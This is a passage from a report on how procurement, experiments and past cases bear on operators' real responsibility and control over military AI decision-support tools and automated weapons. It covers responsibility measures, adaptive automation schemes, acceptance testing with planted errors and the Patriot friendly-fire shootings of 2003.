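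Douer and Meyer conclude that demands to keep a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". They argue that as tools improve, armed forces will have to choose between accepting full autonomy and limiting the technology, since people may otherwise be there only to satisfy a rule. This conclusion goes further than their measure allows. The perfect checker in the table has a share of only 14%, yet she prevents every wrong outcome. A small share is a reason to ask which decisions the operator changes, because those may be the ones that matter most.

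### Judging a single decision

A share of responsibility averaged over many decisions is little help to an inquiry into one of them. Douer and Meyer (2023) therefore proposed two measures for a single past event in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*. These measures also partly address the objection about random disagreement.

The information measure compares three estimates of the probability that an object is real: one from the tool's output, one from the operator's own observation, and one from both. If the combined estimate is close to the operator's own, she supplied most of the information. The reasonableness measure compares the expected value of her action with that of the best available action. It equals 100% if she chose the best action and falls quickly as her choice becomes worse.

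In Douer and Meyer's example, one object in five is real. A tool flags an object, which on its own implies a 72% chance that the object is real. The operator's own observation, taken alone, implies a chance of only 1%. The combined estimate is 8%, so she rejects the object, but it turns out to be real. By these measures, she contributed 79% of the information and her decision was 100% reasonable. She was unlucky, since rejecting objects on this evidence is wrong only 8% of the time.

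An operator who overrules the tool at random will sometimes choose a clearly worse action, and her reasonableness for that action will be close to 0. If an operator really checks an image before she agrees with the tool, her observation affects the combined estimate, so she gets some credit for it. These are improvements, but to apply them an investigator must know what the operator saw and express it as a probability. Douer and Meyer acknowledge that investigators usually observe only the action.

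Another weakness of the reasonableness measure is that it changes with the units the analyst uses for gains and losses. In the example, accepting the object would have been almost 0% reasonable. If the analyst divides every gain and loss by 100, the same choice becomes 85% reasonable, even though the situation is the same. An inquiry would need to fix the scale before it looked at any case. Someone would also have to put a number on killing a civilian, which is a political and legal question, like setting risk thresholds.

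### Calculated, measured and felt responsibility

Douer and Meyer tested their model in two laboratory experiments, reported in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019). In the first, sixty students at Tel Aviv University, most of them from the engineering faculty, played quality inspectors. They judged whether an item was defective from the length of a rectangle on the screen, and a coloured square showed how an automatic aid had classified the item. Each student worked with two aids, one that was right 87% of the time and one that was right 69% of the time. Half had an easy version of the task and half had a hard one, which in effect made them strong or weak inspectors.

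Thirty other students took part in the second experiment. All had the hard task and two good aids, one of which raised far more false alarms because it gave much more weight to missed defects than the students did. In the table, the calculated share is that of a perfectly rational person, and the measured share comes from what the students did. The last column gives the students' average rating of their own contribution, from 1 to 7.

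| Inspector and aid | Calculated share | Measured share | Felt responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong inspector, weaker aid | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Strong inspector, good aid | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Weak inspector, weaker aid | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak inspector, good aid | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Weak inspector, good aid (second experiment) | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Weak inspector, good aid with different priorities (second experiment) | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

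The aid's accuracy had a very large effect on the measured share, with a partial eta squared of 0.69, while the inspector's own ability had a smaller effect, at 0.15. Partial eta squared is the proportion of variation a factor explains after setting aside the variation explained by other factors. In the second experiment, the aid's priorities had a partial eta squared of 0.80.

Douer and Meyer report a correlation of 0.98 between the calculated and measured shares. This is less impressive than it sounds, because it comes from only six group averages and a correlation can be high even when some predictions are far off. In both tests of weak inspectors with a good aid that shared their priorities, the model's predictions were off by more than 30 percentage points. This case should also worry buyers most, since a tool may well find vehicles in drone imagery better than a tired operator does.

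These students contributed more than they should have, which worsened the results. In the first experiment, their sensitivity was 2.0 with the aid, while the aid's alone was 2.3, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangle and copy the coloured square. Douer and Meyer attribute this to overconfidence, since weak inspectors overestimated their ability relative to the aid's. A high measured share of responsibility can therefore mean that people are overriding good advice and making the results worse.

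How responsible the students felt broadly matched what they did, but it depended more on how good they thought the aid was than on how much they had contributed. If operators react the same way, a supplier's impressive demonstration could make them feel less responsible without changing anything they do. However, the questions were about how far the students had relied on the aid, so the ratings measure perceived contribution, not whether the students felt answerable. The students also risked nothing worse than a lower score, and they learned after every trial whether they had been right, whereas an operator who sends an object forward may never learn what it was.

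### How many options an operator needs

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked directly about moral responsibility. They recruited members of the public online and analysed the answers of 274 people, who each supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten short flights. In every flight something went wrong, such as bad weather, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose an action. The screen listed six actions, but an AI system greyed out those it classified as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants had six, four, two or one action available. They could also reject every action.

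In the first nine flights, the system always left the right action available. In the last, every action led to a crash, so that every participant experienced at least one. They then rated how responsible they felt, from 1 to 7.

People with one option felt clearly less responsible than everyone else, and felt they had caused less and understood less. There was no significant difference between two, four and six options. The test result implies that the number of options accounted for about 36% of the variation in felt responsibility, a large effect. People with one option also made better and faster decisions. Those with two options were not significantly more accurate than those with six, so in this study restricting the options improved safety only when it removed the choice.

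When participants felt less responsible, they did not hold the system's developer more responsible. Some of the responsibility seems to have disappeared, at least in their minds, rather than passing to someone else as designers may hope. They also held the AI and its developers about equally responsible. Faas and colleagues find this worrying because an operator who regards software as a moral agent may assume that it has already considered the ethics of its recommendation.

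People with several options made more wrong choices in the first nine flights, so they had caused more crashes by the time they answered. This may partly explain why they felt more responsible. The study also used novices who faced no real consequences, and its system never removed the right action while leaving a wrong one, which a real system might do.

The study is somewhat reassuring about level 2 of the invented tool, at which an operator can confirm or reject each object. Participants felt responsible with only two options, provided that their choice could affect the outcome. Rejecting every action could not save the drone, and participants did so in under 2% of cases. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice, and warn that designers may be tempted to add such choices to make people feel responsible. A reject button in the invented tool would be a pseudo-choice if a rejected object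 returned to the queue under another number.

### Feeling responsible and having influence

The toolkit's procurement practice calls for decisions that users feel responsible for. These experiments suggest that a buyer who measured only that feeling could overestimate or underestimate how responsible users actually are.

People can feel responsible for outcomes they couldn't influence. In the drone study, participants with several options reported considerable responsibility just after a crash that nobody could have prevented, though their earlier mistakes may explain some of it. Devitt describes a more serious version, in which soldiers take on more responsibility than their part in a large system justifies. This can lead to moral injury, the psychological harm people suffer when they feel their work has compromised them ethically. Devitt cites a 2019 air force study in which about 6% of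 pilots of remotely piloted aircraft had post-traumatic stress disorder, but points out that most such pilots suffer neither this nor moral injury. The figure also doesn't separate the effect of feeling responsible from the effects of the rest of the job.

People can also have influence without feeling it. The weak inspectors with a good aid rated their own contribution at only about 2.5 out of 7, although their choices considerably worsened the results. This can easily happen under a veto arrangement, since an operator who does nothing before the 60 seconds run out may not realize that the object went forward because she didn't veto it.

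How responsible operators feel still matters because it can change how they work. Douer and Meyer warn that operators who feel they make no difference may lose motivation or interfere more than they should. Devitt sensibly wants operators to be morally engaged, a state between feeling nothing and being injured by the work. A buyer who has given operators real influence can use a trial to check whether they recognize it. If they catch most planted mistakes but feel they are only clicking buttons, better feedback on their results might help. If they feel fully responsible but catch almost nothing, the problem is more dangerous because everyone, including the operators, may believe the checks work.

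### Blame without control

Sometimes an operator's best option is to follow the tool, and others may still blame him when it fails. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) describes such a job at an Israeli cheese factory. When a sensor reports that a milk container is empty, the control-room operator starts flushing it with detergent. The sensor's alerts are right 99.975% of the time. Operators estimated that they would be right about 90% of the time if they judged from memory whether a container was empty.

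Even when an operator believes there is still milk in the container, the alert has a 99.8% chance of being right. Going to look costs the factory 750 shekels in lost production, and flushing a full container costs about 5,040. If he trusts the alert despite his doubts, the factory loses about 11 shekels on average, compared with 748 if he goes to look. A rational operator therefore always obeys the alert, and his calculated share of the outcome is 0.

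An operator in this factory could apparently be blamed for either trusting an alert or checking it. The researchers asked five employees to judge invented incidents. In one, an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. The one control-room operator in the group thought he bore little responsibility, but the other four held him fully or almost fully responsible. In another incident, the operator doubted an alert, went to look and found the container empty, as the sensor had reported. Three of the five held him responsible for the delay.

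Douer and colleagues acknowledge that five opinions are anecdotal. They compare the pattern to a known tendency to judge others more harshly than oneself, but the students in the two laboratory experiments rated another person's responsibility much like their own. The managers may also have been partly right. In the incident with the ruined milk, the shift supervisor had filled the container half an hour earlier, and a full container lasts about four hours, so the alert was almost certainly false. The supervisor complained that the operator could have called him, which might have been better than flushing or going to look, the only two actions included in the calculation. An average share of 0 therefore does not prove that there was nothing the operator could have done on that occasion.

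Studies with larger groups provide better evidence about blame. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, a paper in Scientific Reports, participants mainly blamed the driver even though they recognised that the automation had made the crash harder for the driver to avoid. *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, reports a less one-sided pattern in three studies with 628 participants, who judged stories about cars, medicine and military decisions. In the first two studies, participants blamed whichever had broken a norm, whether it was a person or a machine. In the third, the more they blamed either the person or the machine, the less they blamed the other.

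If blame depends on whether people followed the norms, the wording of a procedure matters a great deal. Suppose the army's procedure for the invented tool requires operators to "verify every object". Two operators cannot verify 120 objects an hour, so they break the rule on every busy shift. Nobody notices until something goes wrong and an inquiry finds that they did not follow the procedure. Operators who see a draft during the purchase can point out that the rule cannot be followed.

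Devitt uses the term "cooked apple" for a good soldier whom the organisation has put in a situation where she can hardly decide well. Armed forces often blame civilian deaths instead on a few "bad apples", who meant to do harm, or "mad apples", who had lost control of themselves. Devitt fears that AI will create more cooked apples, and that society will punish them while the people who built and deployed the system escape punishment. The related term "moral crumple zone" describes a person who takes the blame for a failure she only partly controlled, much as the front of a car takes the force of a collision.

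Devitt's main example is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona, in 2018. The software kept changing its classification of her, and it warned the test driver only 0.2 seconds before the impact. The year before, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one, which left nobody to keep the driver alert. According to Devitt, the driver bore all the legal liability and Uber none. But the driver had been looking at her phone, and Devitt accepts that she could have prevented the death by watching the road, so she had some control over the outcome she was blamed for. The stronger complaint is that Uber's decisions had made her inattention likely, and that the company could have known this from decades of research on monitoring.

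The American attack on a hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz, which killed 42 people, also fits the pattern only partly. The military disciplined 12 people, including the aircrew and the special forces team on the ground. Devitt argues that nobody at higher levels took responsibility for the human and technical systems that led to the attack. But the 12 included a general, so the punishment extended partway up the chain of command. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity that ran the hospital, asked who was ultimately responsible but never received an answer.

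### Testing the conditions before purchase

Devitt proposes a way to find out whether operators could fairly answer for their decisions. It adds new questions to the critical decision method, an established type of interview in which a researcher takes someone back through a decision step by step. The questions on agency and autonomy cover when the operator felt free to apply her own considerations and when she did not. The questions on capability cover when she felt she had the skills, knowledge and ability to decide. The questions on responsibility cover when she felt responsible, when that feeling stopped, and how she worked out which person or system was responsible at each point.

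Asking operators about particular points in a task is useful when buying a system. An operator may feel in charge when she opens an image, lose that feeling when the countdown appears, and feel responsible again when the receiving officer calls her. If several operators mention the countdown, the buyer knows which part of the screen to change. A general question such as "Do you feel in control?" would probably miss these shifts.

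Devitt reports no trial of the questions, and almost all of them ask what the operator felt. They share the weakness of every measure of feeling, since a confident operator may report full control over decisions that she hardly affects. Devitt recommends using them together with existing tests of situation awareness. A buyer could go further and compare the answers with a record of what the operators did, perhaps along these lines:

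| Condition | What to test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The operator knows the circumstances | Pause the session and ask what the footage shows and how the tool tends to fail | She can repeat the label but cannot describe the object |
| She controls her decision | Compare the effort needed to reject an object with the effort needed to approve it | Approval takes one click and rejection requires a written explanation |
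| She can act in time | Plant mistakes during the busiest period and count how many she stops | She recognises the lorry after it has gone forward |

The trial also needs planted objects that the tool has labelled correctly. Otherwise an operator could get a perfect result by rejecting everything, and the buyer would again mistake disagreement for judgement.

Suppliers may offer a log of every action as evidence of human responsibility. Devitt looked at a 2023 demonstration of Palantir's AI platform for defence, which promised a secure digital record of what operators and the AI had done. The screen included a "validation" option, but the public material did not explain how an operator could check the information before choosing that option. A log that proves an operator pressed the button at 14:32 does not prove that she had seen the footage or could have rejected the object, unless the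 buyer requires the log to record these things too.

The buyer should have the test results before anyone writes the rules on who is responsible for mistakes. If trained operators stop only four in ten planted mistakes within 60 seconds, the procedure should not rely on them to catch the other six. The army can give them more time, show them fewer proposals, or have the commander who insists on the 60-second limit sign to accept the risk.

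## Design studies in which operators set the level

If a trial shows that operators stop only four in ten planted mistakes, the buyer has more ways to respond while engineers can still change the product. Researchers in Britain, the United States and the Netherlands have involved operators at that stage, while designing systems in which the level of human intervention differs from task to task or changes during a mission. They call automation adaptable if the operator changes the level and adaptive if the software does. Most of this work is more than fifteen years old and we can learn little from it about how people work with modern AI models, but buyers still have to decide who may change the level and when.

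### Agreements between pilots and software

The British work grew out of a "safety net" for fast jets, which researchers considered from the late 1980s. The software would notice when a pilot had lost consciousness or become disoriented and would take control until he recovered. Taylor, Brown and Dickson report in *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition* that operators accepted the idea only guardedly, because they doubted it would be reliable or useful in combat, and that overriding the pilot's authority "proved hard to sell". In the Ministry of Defence's three-year Cognitive Cockpit project, the software therefore took over tasks only on terms the pilot had agreed to beforehand.

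The team called its scheme PACT, short for pilot authorisation and control of tasks. Several of its six levels are named using army terms, already familiar to military users, for kinds of support.

| PACT level | What the software does | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 0, Commanded | Nothing | Manual |
| 1, At call | Advises if the pilot asks | Advice |
| 2, Advisory | Advises without being asked | Advice |
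| 3, In support | Advises, and acts if the pilot authorises it | Confirm-first |
| 4, Direct support | Acts unless the pilot revokes the action | Veto |
| 5, Automatic | Acts, though the pilot can interrupt | Automatic |

Before a flight, the pilot sets a level for each task and agrees the conditions under which it may change, an arrangement Taylor and colleagues call a contract. In their example, the software automatically releases chaff, a cloud of reflective material that confuses radar. Once less than 30% of the chaff remains, the level may drop to 4, 2 or 0. At level 4, the software announces each release beforehand, and the pilot can cancel it. This gives the pilot a say in how the last of the chaff is used without requiring approval for every earlier release.

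Levels for different tasks can also move in opposite directions. Later in the same scenario, the software infers that the pilot is under stress and short of capacity. It moves flares from level 3 to level 4, so that releasing them no longer requires his approval. But the aircraft is low on fuel, so the software moves missile-avoidance manoeuvres from level 3 to level 2, where it can only advise. A display lists the changes, and the pilot can ask for the reason or reverse them.

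There is little evidence that this helped. In March 2001 the team demonstrated the system in a scenario difficult enough to defeat an unaided pilot, and a test pilot, Squadron Leader Phil O'Dell, flew it successfully several times. The part in which the pilot becomes disoriented was only walked through on paper. The demonstration showed that one expert could work with the contracts, but Taylor and colleagues report no unaided flights for comparison.

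Aviation Today's *Empathetic Avionics* (2005) describes a later trial by the British company QinetiQ, in which six pilots flew six ground-attack missions in a simulator. The pilots could choose levels of automation while planning, and the software raised the level as their cognitive load increased, which it estimated partly from their brain signals. The lead researcher, Blair Dickson, said the system seemed to improve survivability but that more trials were needed to confirm this. Even a clear improvement would not have shown that the pilots' choices mattered, because the trial also introduced the monitoring and the automation.

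A US Navy laboratory took a more cautious approach, requiring pilots to approve every intervention. Each pilot flew four simulated missions with the aid and four without, so the researchers could compare each pilot's performance in both conditions. Aviation Today reported a 200% increase in targeting, but the experiment was unfinished. A drawback of the approval rule is that an overloaded pilot has to answer one more question before getting any help.

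### Delegating tasks within limits

People usually hand work to each other without requiring approval for each action. An officer tells a sergeant what to achieve and what to avoid, and leaves much of the rest to him. Miller and Parasuraman propose the same approach for software in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*. They redefine a level of automation as a pattern of roles and authorisations across tasks, so one system may have full freedom in one part of a job and none in another.

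For this to work, the operator and the software need a shared breakdown of each task into smaller ones. "Search the valley" might consist of flying to the northern end, following the road and reporting vehicles. The operator can then order the whole search or change only one part. Miller and Parasuraman call their design Playbook, after the set of rehearsed moves that a sports team can call by name. They describe a prototype for planning uncrewed aircraft missions, with an interface and a usage scenario.

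*A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (2005) reports three experiments with a simple version of Playbook. Participants supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag against an equal number of opponents. They directed the robots by choosing ready-made plays, setting points on a route, or both. People did better when they could use both, although their workload rose slightly. In the third experiment, flexible interfaces helped people who supervised four robots but not those who supervised eight, who may have had no attention left for choosing how to delegate.

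An operator of the hypothetical image-search tool might exercise some of her judgement before the first object appeared, by asking for launchers on the northern road until noon and excluding the market square. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory point out that such prior control may be the only feasible kind when communications fail or events move too fast. They want systems to let trained people set limits on time, area and permitted behaviour. But if the market moves to another street, the tool will probably go on excluding the old square, even though a sergeant may notice the change.

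### Adapting the level to workload at sea

Dutch researchers worked on the problem of varying workload, which limits alone do not solve. Arciszewski, De Greef and Van Delft (2009), in *Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System*, observe that fewer people now handle more information with highly automated systems. In intense periods the information may overwhelm them, and in slack periods they may not build enough situation awareness to step in when needed. De Greef and Arciszewski, in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, also warn against both extremes of workload.

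One design study moved work between people and software as the workload changed. It divided the work by object, so the software could identify a routine merchant ship while the officers handled an aircraft that was behaving oddly. This suits decision support better than setting one level of intervention for the whole ship, because the officers keep the cases where their judgement is most likely to matter. However, it depends on the software recognising which contacts are routine.

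In another paper, de Greef and Arciszewski call the choice of a trigger one of the most critical challenges, and compare several. A system might respond to physiological signals, but in 2005 Richard Edwards of Boeing complained that many sensors could detect only whether there was a problem. It might also respond when an operator falls behind, though someone who spends three minutes on an image may be thinking carefully about a difficult case. The operator could ask for help, if she notices in time that she needs it. A rule such as "less than 30% of the chaff remains" doesn't depend on a guess about anyone's state of mind, and operators can check it before they agree to it.

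Civilian researchers have also used explicit rules. Veyrié, Hurter and colleagues set out such rules for an assistant to air traffic controllers, and restricted it to support tasks that are not safety-critical. The Dutch group went on to implement its idea and evaluate it in a more realistic command environment (de Greef, Arciszewski and Neerincx, 2010, *Adaptive automation based on an object-oriented task model*).

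A buyer should not simply copy the cockpit rule that more load leads to more automation. A pilot who is too busy to release chaff against an approaching missile may die if nothing is done, but an object in the invented tool's queue can usually wait. If the tool switched from confirm-first to veto when the operators were overloaded, it would send objects forward automatically just when the operators were least able to stop the wrong ones. The tool should probably respond to overload by proposing fewer objects or alerting a third operator.

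### Moral decisions in human-agent teams

In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (2021), a Dutch team led by Jasper van der Waa studied how people and software might share decisions that involve a choice between values as well as a judgement of fact. The team simulated medical triage with too few resources to treat every patient as the guidelines required. Health care professionals worked under time pressure with a software agent. The team compared three designs that gave the agent different degrees of autonomy, and the agent could explain its reasoning in all three.

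The professionals found the task believable. They felt in control of whether the team acted morally when they could see the consequences quickly, but less in control and less responsible when the consequences emerged much later. They made little use of the explanations during the task, although they said afterwards that these were useful. The researchers suggest that time pressure or too much trust in the agent may explain this.

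The study was exploratory and its participants were not soldiers, but its finding about delay still matters for targeting. An operator who sets limits for the tool in the morning but hears nothing about the results may not connect her choices with what happened. A buyer could require the tool to show operators what was later learned about the objects they approved or rejected, as far as security allows.

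### A fixed level or an adjustable one

The choice between fixed and adjustable levels is partly a choice about when people do the thinking.

| Who sets the level | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer, once | The army can test and teach one arrangement | It may suit neither a rush nor a quiet night |
| Operators, before a mission | They can think without time pressure | Conditions may change during the mission |
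| Operators, during a mission | They can use what they have just learned | Changing the level adds work and may come too late |
| The software, under agreed rules | It can respond when operators are too busy | Operators may not notice which level is in force |

Adjustable levels are much harder to test than fixed ones. Ten tasks with six possible levels each produce more than 60 million combinations, too many for any armed force to try. The Cognitive Cockpit team reduced the number by specifying which levels each task could have and which changes between levels were possible. A buyer can do the same, then have testers try every permitted level and every switch between them. Testers should check in particular that a task is never under a veto when the operator believes it is at confirm-first.

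Operators may also stay at a level for reasons that have little to do with its merits. The Flight Safety Foundation reports a study in which researchers told 18 airline pilots, who averaged more than 11,000 flight hours, to fly an arrival as they would on a routine flight. Setup time may have affected which automation the pilots chose, since one function took time to set up and more time to reprogram if air traffic control changed its instructions. An army that saw its operators leave the invented tool at level 3 all day might conclude that they liked that level, even if they stayed there only because the settings menu was too slow.

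The tool's buyer would do best to set the range of levels and let operators choose within it. If officials locked out level 3 near towns, where civilians are most at risk, a tired team could not clear its backlog there by dropping the approval step. Operators could still use their local knowledge elsewhere.

### Whether operators choose well

The argument so far depends on operators knowing which arrangement is good for them. Andre and Wickens (1995), in *When Users Want What's Not Best for Them*, collected cases in which people preferred a design that did not improve their performance or made it worse. A realistic three-dimensional map can look clearer than a flat one while making distances harder to judge. People notice the clarity at once but discover their errors in judging distance only if someone measures them.

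Two studies by Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter directly address the choice between confirm-first and veto. *Automation Management Strategies* (2000) surveyed airline pilots, who generally preferred to give consent before the automation acted. Their preference shifted towards a veto when time was short, workload was high or the task was not critical. These are sensible reasons that a buyer would want to hear.

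In *Management by Consent in Human-Machine Systems* (2001), Olson and Sarter then tested how well consent works. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Every descent contained a conflict. In some, the instruction contained incompatible goals, and in others the automation carried it out inappropriately. The pilots often missed the conflicts and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. They were particularly bad at noticing faults in how the automation carried out an instruction, and were most likely to miss these when the automation did more than they expected.

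Similarly, an operator may check whether a vehicle is a launcher without noticing that her click to confirm it also sends its location to a second unit. The experiment shows that a preference for being asked is poor evidence that people will notice problems in what they are asked to approve. Because it tested only consent, it does not show that the pilots would have done better with a veto.

Operators can prefer a poor arrangement, but so can engineers, and engineers do not know that footage arrives late on Mondays or that the radio operator also answers the gate. Operators should therefore supply their knowledge of the task, and testers should watch them work. Operators' preferences should be one input among several. Strong dislike deserves particular attention, since people may switch off or work around a system they distrust. The guarded response to the safety net, for example, led the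 British team to a more acceptable design. Where preference and measured performance disagree, the buyer should find out why before following either. Operators who like a poor arrangement may change their minds when they see their own results.

### From task analysis to acceptance testing

A procedure for the invented tool would start with a task analysis. Before anyone discusses levels, researchers watch operators search drone footage by hand and record what they look at, whom they call and where they hesitate. They also time complete checks, because the earlier staffing calculation depends on that figure, and note the difficult cases as well as the average. Afterwards, operators can explain what the observers could not see, such as a doubt that made them rewind the footage.

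Officials then turn this material into scenarios and draft requirements. TU Delft's *System Design & Cognitive Task Load* (2009) presents a design cycle that combines operational demands, human factors knowledge and the expected technology into a set of requirements. Each requirement should rest on a claim that someone can disprove, such as "showing the original footage helps operators recognise farm lorries". Designers build a prototype, test it with people or in a computer simulation, and use the results to revise the requirements.

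The first prototype can be cheap. A few screens, with a researcher in the next room choosing the proposals, are enough to find out whether operators understand what happens when they do nothing. Each operator should try at least two levels, and equal numbers should start with each so that practice does not favour one. Researchers should ask operators which level they prefer both before and after the session. If operators switch from veto to confirm-first after missing a few lorries, their second answer should carry more weight.

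The next step is a fuller simulation with realistic interruptions, at least one busy session and one long quiet one. Some of the tool's proposals should be wrong in ways operators could detect. Researchers should measure workload in more than one way, because people can feel comfortable while missing errors. They can combine ratings on an established questionnaire, such as the NASA Task Load Index, with the share of time operators spend on checks and how quickly they answer radio calls. *Methods and Measures to Evaluate Technologies that Influence Aviator Decision Making* (Roth, Klein and colleagues, 2022) covers this kind of evaluation for military aviation. After the simulation, the responsibility questions described earlier can help explain the results.

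A test with few planted errors gives an imprecise score. If operators catch 18 out of 20, they score 90%, but their true rate could plausibly be between 68% and 99%. A buyer that wants to be fairly sure operators catch more than 80% of errors can plant 100 and set the pass mark at 87. Operators with a true rate of 80% would then pass less than 5% of the time, while those with a true rate of 90% would pass about 88% of the time. These figures assume that each error is an independent test of equal difficulty, so the errors should be varied and spread over many operators.

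If 5% of the proposals in such a test are planted errors, it takes 2,000 proposals to include 100 errors. At 64 proposals an hour, that is about 31 hours for one pair of operators, or roughly four hours each for eight pairs. Planting errors in only 1% of proposals would be more realistic for a good tool, but would take one pair about 156 hours. The buyer can save time by planting a larger share of errors, but operators who see an error every few minutes will probably be more alert than they would be in service.

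Acceptance testing repeats the trial on the finished product with operators who did not help design it, because people who spent months on the prototype know its weaknesses and may do better than a newcomer. The supplier should know the pass marks in advance, but not which images contain the errors. After an important update, the army should run at least a shorter version of the test again. The Center for War Studies recommends constant feedback between the people involved at different stages, so whoever writes the next version's requirements should see the full results, not only whether the product passed.

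### A sample requirement

A NATO research group has drafted requirements that buyers can adapt, based on six dimensions of human control. Boardman and McNeish list these as freedom of choice, the ability to affect the system, time to decide, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what it will do. One draft requires a system to provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand the situation, decide and act. Each project must put its own measurable limit in the brackets, because otherwise a supplier could claim that five seconds was sufficient.

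For the invented tool, one requirement could read: "In an acceptance trial under realistic conditions, pairs of trained operators working at level 2 shall meet all four of the following conditions." The figures are only examples, and a real project would have to use trials to set its own.

| Condition | Illustrative limit | Who would have to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Load | The tool presents at most 16 new proposals in any 15 minutes, and operators rate their workload no higher than in manual search | Operators, human factors specialists and the commander who will receive fewer objects |
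| Checking time | A full check with the original footage takes 90 seconds or less on average, with no countdown | Operators, legal advisers and the supplier |
| Planted errors caught | Operators stop at least 87 of 100 wrong proposals and reject no more than 10% of correct ones | The officials who set risk thresholds, legal advisers and testers |
| Time to override | In at least 95 of 100 attempts, one action recalls an approved object within 10 seconds | Operators, the receiving officers and the supplier |

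The four conditions have to apply together, because operators could easily catch 87 errors if they saw only five proposals an hour or rejected nearly all of them. They could also keep their workload low by approving everything. Procurement officials would also have to specify what happens to proposals above the limit of 16, for example that the tool stores them for later review.

A supplier may fairly object that it cannot guarantee how well soldiers perform. To address this, the contract can make the army responsible for training and require each operator to pass a basic image-recognition test before the trial. If qualified operators still fail, the parties need to find out whether the screen, the tool's proposals or the procedure caused the failure, and the contract should specify who pays to correct it.

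The limit on planted errors is the hardest to agree on. If the tool runs around the clock, 5% of its 64 hourly proposals are wrong, and operators miss 13% of those, about ten wrong objects a day reach the receiving officer. Operators can tell officials whether a lower figure is achievable, and testers can check that claim. To decide whether ten a day is acceptable, the officials who set risk thresholds would also need to know how many the receiving officer is likely to catch.

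## What happened with systems in service

A buyer who plants errors in an acceptance test learns how operators handle a tool's mistakes before lives depend on it. In combat, the US Army learned how crews handled the mistakes of Patriot, an air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Although Patriot is a weapon rather than a decision support system, crews can run it under a confirm-first or a veto arrangement, and official inquiries have described how they did so.

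### How Patriot's level of intervention drifted

Patriot needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, recounts in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how the balance between the two modes shifted.

| Period | How units used Patriot | Reason |
|---|---|---|
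| From January 1984 | Semi-automatic, because guidance ruled out automatic mode | Early studies found that the software handled ambiguous situations badly |
| 1991 Gulf War | Automatic, against Iraqi Scud missiles | People could not control each step of a missile engagement in time |
| 1991 to March 2003 | Growing reliance on automatic mode | Apparent success against the Scuds |
| After the first shooting in 2003 | Automatic, with launchers on standby | Commanders wanted a second look |
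| After the second shooting | No firing without Air Force approval | The Air Force withdrew the units' authority |

The 1984 guidance was cautious, much as experienced operators might have advised, but it did not last. Commanders and crews could abandon it because the software already had an automatic mode. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the company had adapted this mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and radar tracks are easier to misread.

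The original design still mattered because the automatic mode gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement without taking it over. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning the Army about relying on this mode, but he could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training. After the 2003 shootings, a member of the Army's investigating team told him that he had predicted everything that happened.

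### The British Tornado

The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their radar displayed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic identification request, got no reply and fired in self-defence. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that the aircrew did not know about.

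According to the inquiry, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the time at less than 10 seconds. The two figures may cover different parts of the engagement, but neither account gives a starting point. A crew could ask a neighbouring unit about the track in a minute, but could do little more than read the symbol in 10 seconds.

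Even a full minute would have been of limited use, because the crew had few ways to check the system's classification. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through another battery. They also lacked the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The classification they had to judge was based on engineers' criteria that covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The inquiry thought these criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat.

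The inquiry found that the Tornado would probably have been saved if the Patriot crew had waited, because the aircraft's path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it. But waiting would have been a terrible choice if the symbol had been correct, and the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), control officers had spent 12 years training mainly for ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to stay aware of other air traffic had weakened.

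The public accounts leave the crew's role somewhat unclear. The British inquiry describes the crew launching the missile, which sounds like a human decision, but the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, describes Patriot's operating procedure in the war as largely automatic. Both descriptions could be accurate if a launch required the crew to act but they had learned to follow whatever the screen showed. The British inquiry found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement. US Central Command found no negligence and disciplined nobody, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

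### The Navy F/A-18

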